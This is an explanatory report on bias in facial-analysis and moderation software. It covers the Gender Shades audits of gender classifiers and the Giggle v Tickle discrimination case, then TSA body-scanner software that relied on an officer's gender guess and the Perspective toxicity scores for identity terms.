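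Face recognition is a different task from gender classification, which does not identify people. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a think tank that took Amazon's side in a later dispute, explains that recognition software compares faces. It either checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone unlocks, or searches a database for similar faces, as when police look for a suspect.

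### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) published the first widely known test of these products, *Gender Shades*. They suspected that the usual collections of test photographs were too unbalanced to reveal some errors. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of those in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of those in Adience, which was made for testing gender classifiers.

They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to divide skin into six types. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They labelled each person as a woman or a man based on name, title (such as "Ms") and appearance.

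In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that each classifier mislabelled. The group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 271 | 318 | 296 | 385 | 1,270 |
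| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's classifier misclassified the gender of more than a third of the darker-skinned women, while random guessing would misclassify about half. No classifier tested had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

A customer who saw only the overall accuracy in the last column would not have known how the errors differed by gender and skin tone. IBM's overall accuracy was 87.9%, which means about 154 mistakes. Roughly 94 involved darker-skinned women, 38 darker-skinned men, 21 lighter-skinned women and one a lighter-skinned man. Darker-skinned women therefore accounted for 61% of the mistakes, though they made up only 21% of the people tested.

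An unbalanced collection would have hidden the problem even more. In IJB-A, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If the error rates for each group had stayed the same on a collection with that mix, IBM's classifier would have had an overall accuracy of about 95%, and Microsoft's about 98%. Breaking the results down by sex alone also hides differences, because IBM's 20.3% error rate for women is an average of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 7.1% for lighter-skinned women.

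### Why darker-skinned women fared worst

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked only at the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp, consistently lit and included people of all skin types. They ran this check because the African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, and poor photographs might have caused the errors. On the South African portraits, Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on the men or the lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

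Skin colour alone can't explain these results, since Face++ was slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, that were rare in the training data. A later study by Muthukumar and colleagues, summarised by Scheuerman and colleagues, fits this idea. It found that neither skin type nor hair length predicted whether a classifier would be right, while the eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most, so the classifiers may have relied partly on make-up.

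The companies didn't disclose their training data, so outsiders could not confirm any of this.

### The re-test

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested software from two companies not in the first study, Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American company.

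| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | under 1% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | about 2% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | about 4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies from the first study improved most on the group they had served worst. Their overall accuracy also rose, although developers sometimes worry that making a system fairer will make it less accurate. IBM's software still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Software from Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but its results for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the other three companies a year earlier.

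This suggests that naming companies publicly makes them fix their products, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. MIT News quotes a scientist at one of the vendors who said its new model had been in development for eight or nine months and wasn't specifically a response to the paper. The companies could also have tuned their software to portraits of politicians. The researchers hadn't given them the collection of portraits, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild it.

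More varied training data probably accounted for much of the improvement. VentureBeat reported that in June 2018 Microsoft expanded its data across skin tones, genders and ages, and that this cut its error rate for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. The scientist quoted by MIT News mentioned both half a million balanced images and a different neural network, so the data may not be the only cause.

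IBM built a collection of pictures called Diversity in Faces to address the problems the first study had found. It took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without giving the people in them a chance to refuse.

### Amazon's objection

Amazon rejected the re-test within a day of its release in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, argued in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the paper was misleading. Wood wrote that the paper set out to expose weaknesses in face recognition but tested only facial analysis, a separate feature that labels things like gender, smiles and glasses.

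Wood was right that an error rate for gender labels doesn't measure how often Amazon's software, Rekognition, would pick out the wrong suspect. But Amazon sold the gender labels too, and they were wrong for almost a third of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini replied that bias in one product that analyses faces is a reason to doubt the company's others (quoted in WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*). A group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, publicly sided with Buolamwini that April (Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019)).

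Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face recognition programs. The programs wrongly matched pictures of two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as pictures of two different white people, depending on the program. The rate of wrong matches was often highest for African American women. These results support the general worry about recognition software, but they don't measure Amazon's.

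Wood also complained that the researchers hadn't said what confidence threshold they used. Buolamwini and Raji had accepted whichever label the software rated more likely. A threshold can greatly change the error rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30 of 100 women. With a threshold of 99%, it might label only 60 of them and get two wrong. Its error rate would fall from 30% to about 3%, but 40 women would get no label. On a copy of the *Gender Shades* test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against the 17% in the re-test, because it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence.

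A confidence threshold is a sensible precaution if the customer has another way to handle people who score below it. Buolamwini pointed out that customers often keep the default settings and that software can give wrong answers high confidence scores. Amazon told police to use a 99% threshold when searching for suspects, but a sheriff's office in Oregon said it neither set nor used one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it used the results only as leads.

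Amazon's best point was that the re-test used an old version of Rekognition, from before a November 2018 update. Amazon had tested the new version on 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. If that is right, Amazon had fixed much of the problem. But it published neither the photographs nor the error rates. Ethnic groups also contain people of many skin tones, and Wood didn't report results for women and men separately within each group, which is where *Gender Shades* had found the largest gaps. Buolamwini also asked how many customers had moved to the new version.

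### Transgender and non-binary people

*Gender Shades* measured accuracy for people the researchers perceived as women or men, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities. Scheuerman and colleagues addressed this by using what people called themselves. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that users had put on their own pictures. They kept only clear photographs of a single face with at least three-quarters of it visible. The table shows how often four services returned the label that matched the hashtag.

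| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #agender, #genderqueer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the services labelled about three in ten trans men as female and one in eight trans women as male. *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), CU Boulder's announcement of the study, gives an error rate of more than a third for transgender people, but only Amazon's error rate for trans men was that high.

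Scheuerman and colleagues think the training data contained few transgender people, or only those who look like typical cisgender men and women. They also suspect that the software accepts a narrower range of faces as male than as female, which would explain why it misclassified trans men more often. Both explanations are guesses, because the training data is secret.

The percentages are rough for other reasons too. Trans men who tag their selfies #transman may look different from those who don't, and some of the people in the #man and #woman photographs are probably transgender. Microsoft's perfect score for women comes from 100 photographs instead of 350. Still, the 27-point gap between #man and #transman is too large for these problems to explain.

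The researchers entered the zeros in the last row without running a test, because the services could answer only "male" or "female" (Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine") and both answers are wrong for someone who is neither. Even a classifier that labelled every man and woman correctly would be right on only four of the seven hashtags, or 57% of the photographs. Every service labelled one genderqueer user female, although that person had written in capitals that nobody should call them "she" or "girl".

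### What the label is supposed to mean

The researchers in this study counted it as an error when the software labeled a trans man female, because they took his own description as the truth. Someone who wanted the software to report the sex on his birth record would count the same label as correct. Buolamwini and Gebru found nothing in the vendors' documentation to clarify whether the labels stood for gender identity or biological sex. In practice, rather than reporting either one, the software estimates which label the people who prepared its training data would have given a similar face.

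The confusion began in the research the products draw on. *The Misgendering Machines*, a 2018 study by Keyes, examined how academic papers on automatic gender recognition use the word "gender". Of 58 papers, more than 90% treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Among papers that focused on gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical, according to Biometric Update's *Researcher says facial recognition models perpetuate discrimination against trans people*.

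The first assumption explains the zeros in the Instagram results. If gender can't change, a photograph from before someone's transition seems to be valid evidence of their current gender. If gender is purely physical, a camera can capture all the information needed to determine it, and there is no reason to ask the person. Keyes's figures describe papers, not products, but all the services that Scheuerman and colleagues studied a year later made the first assumption.

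### Better data or no label

Training on more varied photographs seems to have made the software more accurate for darker-skinned women. It could presumably also help trans men and trans women, at least those who want the software to classify them as men and women.

Adding a third label for non-binary people wouldn't work, because they have no common appearance. Software trained to recognize transgender or non-binary people by their faces would also help a government that wanted to find them. Scheuerman and colleagues urge developers to consider that risk before collecting photographs of these groups.

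The other remedy is to stop selling gender labels. Google did so in 2020, when its image-tagging software replaced gendered tags such as "man" and "woman" with "person". It had less to remove than its rivals because it had never offered a classifier that returned "male" or "female" for a face. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes the company's reason, that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance".

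IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, during the protests over racism in the United States, and shut down its service. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender labels from its face software. Within three years, two of the four classifiers in the Instagram study had therefore been withdrawn or were due to be. Amazon kept its gender label after Microsoft's announcement. The error rates in this section date from 2017 to 2019 and may not apply to software on sale in 2026.

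Withdrawing gender labels can make bias harder to measure. A picture agency, for example, can use rough gender labels to check whether nearly all its photographs of doctors show men. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that gender labels can help to reduce bias, but suggest that describing what is visible would work better for many other purposes. A cosmetics company that wants to reach people who wear make-up could use a "make-up" tag to find them, whatever their gender.

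A few companies have stopped offering software that reads gender from a face, but the practice continues. Customers can go to another vendor, and chatbots that accept photographs often describe the person pictured as a man or a woman without being asked.

### People who don't want a label

Some people object to software labelling their gender at all, however accurate it is. Scheuerman and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which all the transgender participants were concerned about what automatic gender recognition could do to their safety, freedom and wellbeing. Buolamwini wrote in her reply to Amazon that face software in general can be used for mass surveillance or discrimination even if it is perfectly accurate.

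The objection isn't decisive for everyone, since some transgender people told the interviewers that a correct label could be affirming. Scheuerman and colleagues found a trans woman who wrote that she was struggling that day with dysphoria, the distress that a mismatch between body and gender can cause. The software tagged her picture "lady" and "girl", which might have pleased her. Another trans woman had complained that she spent an hour getting ready only for someone in a shop to call her "sir". Three of the four services also labelled her male.

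How much accuracy matters depends on what happens next. If a Berlin ticket machine misreads a woman, she pays more than the woman behind her, and a better classifier would fix that. If the same kind of software guards the door of a women's changing room, a non-binary person or a trans woman may not want any machine to rule on the question, right or wrong. (Giggle, a social app for women, used software like this to decide who could join, and airport body scanners have sorted passengers into the same two categories.)

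Asking people their gender would be simpler in most of these cases. The ticket machine could have had a button for the women's discount. A few men would have pressed it, and the transport company would have lost a little money, but women would not have had to look female to the software to get the discount.

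## Gender checks in an app and at airport scanners

Giggle for Girls, an Australian social app for women, used a gender classifier to check every applicant's selfie. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, lost her access in 2021 and sued the company and its founder, Sall Grover. The court heard sworn evidence about how the check worked and who made each decision, which is rare for such a product.

The software accepted Tickle, and a person removed her about seven months later. VGSO's *Full Federal Court hands down landmark decision on gender identity discrimination* (2026), a summary by lawyers for the Victorian state government, gives the mistaken impression that the software shut her out.

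### What the software decided and what Grover decided

New users gave a phone number and took a selfie. Software from Kairos, whose classifier did badly on darker-skinned women in the 2018 re-test, classified the face as male or female. People classified as female got in, and everyone else saw a message asking them to try again. In *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)*, the trial judge, Bromwich (2024), accepted Grover's evidence that she had chosen a lenient setting to avoid turning women away because of a bad photograph, while still keeping out most men.

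The software supposedly got 94% of faces right, but that figure doesn't show how the errors were split between women and men. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. A strict setting might refuse 100 women and admit 20 men, while a lenient one might refuse 30 women and admit 90 men. Both make 120 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, so both are 94% accurate, but the lenient setting leaves someone with 90 men to find and remove instead of 20.

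At Giggle, Grover, her mother and a friend looked through the selfies of people the software had admitted and blocked anyone who looked male to them. Bromwich thought Grover did nearly all of this herself. Between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join, so she had probably fallen behind.

The software accepted Tickle's selfie in February 2021. Bromwich concluded that Grover most likely first looked at the selfie that September, took Tickle for a man and blocked her. Grover couldn't remember doing so, but she agreed in court that she would have based the decision on the photograph. When Tickle emailed to ask what had happened, Grover offered to look into it personally. She later blocked Tickle's phone number and never let her back in.

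Companies often defend automated decisions by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and Austria's employment service won its case partly on that ground. Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter*, a law firm's comment on the Tickle case, warns that a human reviewer "can introduce the very discrimination the system was meant to prevent". The warning is sound, but it makes the software sound fairer than it was. Giggle used the software to keep out people who looked male, and Grover, as the human reviewer, applied much the same test more strictly.

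The software may well have turned away other transgender women. In the Instagram study, commercial classifiers labelled about one in eight trans women as male. Giggle received no alert when the software refused someone, and the trial didn't examine those refusals. Tickle's acceptance is a single result from a lenient setting, so it is weak evidence of how the software treated transgender women in general.

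### Indirect discrimination, then direct

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act has covered gender identity since 2013. It defines the term to include a person's gender-related identity, appearance and mannerisms.

In August 2024 Bromwich ruled that Giggle and Grover had indirectly discriminated against Tickle. He rejected her claim of direct discrimination because she had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender. On the evidence, Grover had glanced at a selfie and taken Tickle for a man. But the app in effect required users to look like cisgender women, which disadvantaged transgender women whether or not Grover knew they were transgender. The law would have allowed the requirement if it was reasonable, but Grover's side made no real attempt to show that it was. Bromwich awarded Tickle A$10,000. He refused to order an apology because it would inevitably have been insincere.

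Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026 three judges of the same court ruled unanimously for Tickle and replaced the finding of indirect discrimination with the more serious finding of direct discrimination. The Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026) lists two such acts, removing her from the app and refusing to let her back in.

The appeal judges didn't think Grover needed to know that Tickle was transgender to have broken the Act. The Act protects appearance, and Grover had acted on Tickle's appearance. If ignorance were a defence, transgender people would have to reveal their history to strangers before the law protected them. Equality Australia, an LGBTQ+ rights group that intervened in the appeal, writes in its *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026) that the judges also saw evidence that Grover knew, before she reviewed the photograph, that Tickle identified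 as a woman. Bromwich had thought Grover probably didn't know.

The judges also had to decide whom to compare Tickle with, since the Act requires a comparison with someone in the same situation. Grover's lawyers proposed a cisgender man. The app would have blocked him too, so by that comparison it treated Tickle no worse. The judges chose a cisgender woman, whom the app would have kept. They reasoned that comparing Tickle with a man would repeat the discrimination she alleged.

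This choice practically decides the case, and someone who thinks sex at birth is what matters will find it circular. The judges also gave a further reason. Justice Perry pointed out that a cisgender man would not be in the same situation, because he would not be applying in the honest belief that a women's app was meant for him (Motro and Bianchini, 2026, *Re-examining the prohibition of gender identity discrimination*).

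The judges held that the requirement to look like a cisgender woman could not support a finding of indirect discrimination. Its purpose was to exclude everyone born male, so it was not a neutral rule that happened to hurt transgender women. The change matters for later cases because a company accused of direct discrimination can't argue that its rule was reasonable.

The judges doubled the damages to A$20,000. Of this, A$8,000 was for Grover's conduct after the event, including public comments that portrayed Tickle as a predatory man.

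A transgender woman whom the software itself refused could probably use the same reasoning, although no Australian court has decided such a case. She would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about her, because the company chose to judge users by appearance when it installed software to keep out faces that look male.

Grover then asked Australia's highest court to hear the case. Six judges decided the request on 10 September 2026 (High Court of Australia, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026). They refused it, finding "no reason to doubt" the appeal judges' reading of the part of the Act that permits special measures for equality (Watson, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*, 2026). The refusal ended the litigation. The app had been offline since August 2022, and Grover had said she would not reopen it unless the courts found the exclusion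 lawful.

### Grover's argument for single-sex spaces

Grover holds that a woman is an adult human female, that nobody can change sex, and that women are entitled to spaces without anyone born male. On this view, a space that admits transgender women is no longer a women's space. Her side supported her position with statements from 14 people, most of them users of the app, about why female-only spaces matter to them. It also relied on a paper by Helen Joyce of the British campaign group Sex Matters. Joyce argues that women need their own spaces for safety from sexual assault and harassment, for privacy, and to organise and help one another.

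In court, Grover's side made this argument as a defence under the Act, saying the app was a special measure to bring about equality between men and women, which the Act allows. The judges never decided whether it was, because they held that a measure to help women as compared with men doesn't excuse discrimination on a different ground. Otherwise, Motro and Bianchini explain, a women-only swimming class could refuse lesbians, and a landlord who reserved flats for women could turn away breastfeeding women.

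That is a strong answer to the legal defence, but it doesn't settle what the law ought to be. The appeal judges stressed that they could not act on their own view of whether the law was desirable. Law and Religion Australia's commentary *Giggle v Tickle, the Federal Court Appeal* (2026) calls the decision legally wrong and urges Parliament to restore a clear definition of sex and protect single-sex spaces. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to define "man" and "woman" by sex at birth. In May 2026 Alison Penfold, an MP for the Nationals, introduced a bill that would do so and expressly protect women-only services such as shelters and changing rooms. Britain's Supreme Court had already interpreted the country's equality law that way in April 2025.

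The ruling is also narrower than some critics suggest. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026) notes that organisations can still run women's refuges, that competitive sports may exclude people where strength or physique matters, and that the Commission can grant exemptions for up to five years. Another exception covers services that can only be provided to one sex. Giggle relied on none of these general exemptions, so the courts did not have to decide how they apply to transgender women.

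Even if Parliament allowed apps to admit only people born female, a selfie would still be a poor test of sex at birth. Kairos's software accepted Tickle, and software or a hurried reviewer can also reject a woman with a square jaw and short hair.

### How airport scanners used gender

At US airports the order was reversed. A person guessed the traveller's gender, and software relied on the guess. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, began using full-body scanners after a man tried to blow up a plane in 2009 with explosives hidden in his underwear. The scanners form an image of the body using millimetre waves, which pass through clothing. At first, officers looked at the images themselves. According to the National Center for Transgender Equality's *TSA Posts Info for Trans Travelers*, TSA began switching in 2011 to software that looks for suspicious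 objects automatically. This spared passengers from having a stranger look at an image of their unclothed body.

Transgender travellers had this problem before the switch. In December 2010, NCTE and two other groups complained to TSA about officers who had interrogated two transgender men because their bodies looked different from what the officers expected.

In 2019, ProPublica described how the automatic version worked. Before the passenger stepped in, an officer pressed a pink button for female or a blue one for male, usually after looking at the passenger for a few seconds. The software was programmed to expect a penis on anyone scanned as male and breasts on anyone scanned as female. If it detected something unexpected, it marked the area on an outline of a body, and an officer patted the passenger down. The screen didn't show whether the software had detected a weapon or a body part.

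The table shows where this rule would tend to produce false alarms.

| Passenger's body | Pink button (female) | Blue button (male) |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts, no penis | no alarm | chest |
| Penis, no breasts | groin | no alarm |
| Breasts and a penis | groin | chest |

The last row describes a transgender woman who has grown breasts through hormone treatment but has not had genital surgery. Neither button is right for her, so better guessing by the officer wouldn't help. The top row shows why the scanners also flagged some cisgender women. Several told ProPublica that their breasts had set off the alarm after an officer scanned them as male. They attributed the officers' mistakes to short hair or, in one case, baggy clothes.

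Whether this software counts as AI depends on the definition. *Aviation Security* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls it "automated recognition software". It qualifies if AI includes any program that interprets images and flags things in them. The public can't tell whether it meets a narrower definition, software that learned from examples, because neither TSA nor the manufacturer, L3Harris, would explain to ProPublica how the software identifies threats.

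### What travellers reported

In September 2017, a scanner at Fort Lauderdale airport in Florida flagged the groin of Olivia, a 36-year-old transgender woman. An officer patted her down, then patted her down again in a private room. Olivia explained what the officer was touching. She said a supervisor told her that a man would have to search her, which TSA's rules forbid, and that she could not fly if she refused. In tears, she pulled down her skirt and underwear to prove she was hiding nothing, and the officers let her go.

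In response to her complaint, TSA said the officers had followed procedure and didn't mention that she had undressed. ProPublica supported her account with her original complaint, her photographs of the officers and a recording from the end of the incident, but the private rooms have no cameras.

ProPublica also found that 298 civil rights complaints to TSA between January 2016 and April 2019 concerned the screening of transgender people. That was 5% of the total, although transgender people make up slightly less than 1% of the population. The true share may have been higher, because TSA had filed Olivia's complaint under a heading for gender issues that were "not transgender". That heading covered another 15% of complaints, and TSA couldn't say how many of them resembled hers.

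The number of complaints is weak evidence of how often the scanners raised false alarms. TSA was screening more than 2 million people a day, so if transgender people flew as often as everyone else, up to 20,000 of them passed through its checkpoints daily. By comparison, 298 complaints in 40 months is very few, so either most trips went smoothly or most people with bad experiences never complained.

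Some evidence supports the second explanation. ProPublica asked transgender and gender-nonconforming people about their experiences at checkpoints and received 174 replies, many describing humiliating treatment after a scanner alarm. Only 14 of these people had filed a complaint. Among the rest, some didn't know how, and others feared outing themselves or didn't want to relive the experience. People with bad stories were more likely to reply, so the replies don't show how common the problem was, but they suggest that complaints greatly understate it.

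The best estimate comes from the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey. *Travel & Airport Security*, from the transgender rights group A4TE, reports that 43% of respondents who had gone through airport security in the previous year had at least one problem related to their gender identity or expression. That figure counts problems of any kind at the checkpoint, so it isn't an alarm rate either.

One officer told ProPublica that, as a workaround, she picked a button at random, waited for the passenger to step out, pointed at the screen and asked, "Did I scan you right?" If the answer was no, she scanned the person again with the other button. This took a few extra seconds and avoided some needless searches, but it couldn't help anyone in the bottom row of the table.

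### The data TSA did not collect

By 2022 TSA had used the scanners for more than a decade without recording whom it sent for additional screening after a scan. Officials at all four airports GAO's auditors visited, and all seven outside organisations the auditors interviewed, said that the scanners or other practices could single out certain passengers more often, including transgender people, people with disabilities and those who wear religious headwear. Nobody could say how much more often this happened. TSA also couldn't count the discrimination complaints that had proved justified or led to disciplinary action, because it kept the details in separate systems that lacked the necessary fields.

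GAO recommended that TSA collect data on these referrals, use it to check whether screening complied with TSA's rules against discrimination, tell passengers how to complain, and improve its analysis of complaints. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs TSA, agreed. An October 2023 follow-up to GAO's *Aviation Security* found that seven of nine recommendations from that report and an earlier one were still open, although TSA had taken steps to carry them out.

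TSA could have learned a lot without asking who was transgender. For instance, it could have counted how often the scanner flagged the groin of someone scanned as female, and how often the resulting search found nothing. If many of these searches found nothing, that would have shown that the setting caused needless searches, whether or not the passengers were transgender.

### Gender-neutral software

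L3Harris told ProPublica in 2019 that it was developing software that could screen people without male and female images. In March 2022, TSA announced that it would replace the gender-based software, starting later that year. The new software removes the pink and blue buttons, so the officer no longer has to guess a passenger's gender and the scanner applies the same rules to everyone.

TSA bought the scanners to find explosives hidden in underwear, and software that ignored every unexpected shape in that area would miss them. Without a male or female template to rely on, the new version has to be better at telling a body from an object.

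TSA said it wanted to reduce false alarms for transgender passengers, according to Security Magazine's *GAO recommends TSA assess discrimination in passenger screening*. It is hard to tell whether it succeeded, because TSA had no record of how often the old software flagged transgender passengers. An overall fall in alarms would not be enough to show this, since it could come mostly from cisgender travellers with bulky clothes or full pockets.

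Policy on who does the pat-down has become less certain. TSA told ProPublica in 2019 that it should be an officer of the gender the traveller presents as. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two sexes and to treat them as unchangeable, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. The order doesn't mention scanner software. But false alarms set off by a transgender woman's body matter even more now, because a man might search her.

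## Moderation software that flags LGBTQ+ speech and women's bodies

Newspapers and social media platforms receive far more comments and pictures than their staff can check, so they use software to find the ones that might break the rules. Like the airport scanners, this software raises false alarms more often for some groups than for others. It has rated harmless sentences about being gay as abusive and ordinary photographs of women as sexual, and people may never find out that it hid their posts.

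### Perspective and the word "gay"

The best-documented example is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1, which journalists usually write as a percentage. A high score means the comment resembles ones that people labelled toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The website then decides how to use the score.

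Perspective launched in February 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reported that it let the New York Times expand its reader comments tenfold.

That summer, Wired used Perspective's scores to map the rudest online commenters in the United States, and ranked Vermont the worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, typed in plain statements to see what the software counted as toxic. A reporter then ran similar tests for Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). The table combines scores from that article, from *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) and from a guide for developers by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning project.

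| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| "I am a man" | 20% |
| "I am a lesbian" | 51% |
| "I am a gay woman" | 66% |
| "I am a white man" | 66% |
| "I am a white woman" | 77% |
| "I am a black woman" | 85% |
| "I am a gay black woman" | 87% |

None of these sentences is rude. Words for race raised the score at least as much as words for sexuality. Whether a sentence was flagged also depended on the website's cut-off. A cut-off of 70%, which researchers have often used, would have flagged "I am a gay black woman" but not "I am a gay woman".

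A person familiar with Jigsaw told Roberts that such phrases often appeared in comments that also contained swear words or other offensive language. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw documented this pattern in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They studied a model trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

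In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, 100,000 of them would include 9,600 toxic ones, of which 288 would contain "gay". In total, 500 comments would contain the word, so about 58% of the comments that mentioned it would be toxic, six times the average rate. A model trained on these comments can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse.

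The counts don't explain every score in the table. "White" was only slightly more common in toxic comments (0.9%) than in comments overall (0.7%), yet "I am a white man" scored 66%. Perspective's training data also went beyond Wikipedia, so its counts may have been different.

### Retraining with harmless sentences

Dixon and colleagues repaired their model by adding harmless text to its training data. They listed 51 identity terms and found those most over-represented in toxic comments. For each of these terms, they added enough harmless examples to bring its share of toxic texts down to the average. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short.

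Harmless comments containing these words were scarce, which had caused the bias. The researchers therefore took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. They checked 1,000 of the passages and found that 99.5% were harmless.

To test the result, they inserted identity terms into set phrases, half of them harmless ("I am a gay person, ask me anything") and half abusive ("gay people are gross and universally terrible"). This gave them 77,000 examples. They then calculated the false positive rate, here the share of harmless examples flagged, both for the whole test (FPR) and for each term t (FPRₜ), and added up the differences:

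unevenness = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

If the model treated every term alike, the total would be zero. The repair cut it by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't help (the total was 77.72), so the improvement came from the choice of text, not the extra data. The total for missed abuse also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73.

The repair barely reduced the model's overall quality. On ordinary comments, the chance that the model would rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. But most of the unevenness remained, and the test covered only simple sentences containing terms on the researchers' list.

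It is less clear how much Perspective itself improved. According to Fortune (2019), Jigsaw said a training technique had reduced the bias against gay and Black people. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* tested the service again three years after the first complaints and found it much better. However, in a 2018 critique archived in the AI Incident Database, a developer argued that Jigsaw had lowered all the scores in its online demonstration without fundamentally changing the model.

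A later test fits either view. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "French man" instead. Both scores are far below those of 2017, but the first is still about ten times the second. The two sentences differ in race, gender and nationality at once, so it's unclear from the test which word mattered.

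### How an overall error rate hides the gap

An invented example shows why Dixon and colleagues measured errors separately for each term. A newspaper receives 10,000 comments in a month, and its software flags some of them as abusive.

| | Comments with "gay" | Comments without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 200 | 9,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 60 | 270 |
| Abusive | 100 | 700 |
| Abusive but not flagged | 5 | 140 |

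The false positive rate is 30% for comments with "gay" (60 of 200) and 3% for the others (270 of 9,000). The combined rate is 3.6%, which hides the gap much as overall accuracy did in *Gender Shades*. Comments with "gay" make up 2% of the harmless comments but 18% of those wrongly flagged.

The harm depends on how the newspaper handles flagged comments. If it deletes them all, readers will find it hard to discuss anything to do with being gay. Dixon and colleagues point out that if staff instead read every comment before publication, starting with the flagged ones, harmless comments with "gay" might appear sooner than the rest.

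### Drag queens and white nationalists

Adding harmless sentences helps with neutral words like "gay", but it helps less when people use real insults in a friendly way. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists'.

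The researchers read the tweets and found that Perspective had not accounted for their social context. Earlier studies of queer speech had described "mock impoliteness", friendly insults that help LGBTQ+ people cope with hostility. If one drag queen tells another, "I hate you, bitch, you look incredible", it is a compliment. Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it or to whom, so it can't distinguish such a compliment from an attack.

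The comparison with white nationalists is a little unfair because Jigsaw designed Perspective to detect rudeness. Someone who politely argues for expelling a minority isn't being rude in the ordinary sense, so a low score may be correct by Jigsaw's definition. It would be a mistake to use the score as a measure of hatred. Dias Oliva and colleagues also measured scores rather than removals, so their results don't show that any drag queen's tweet was removed because of Perspective.

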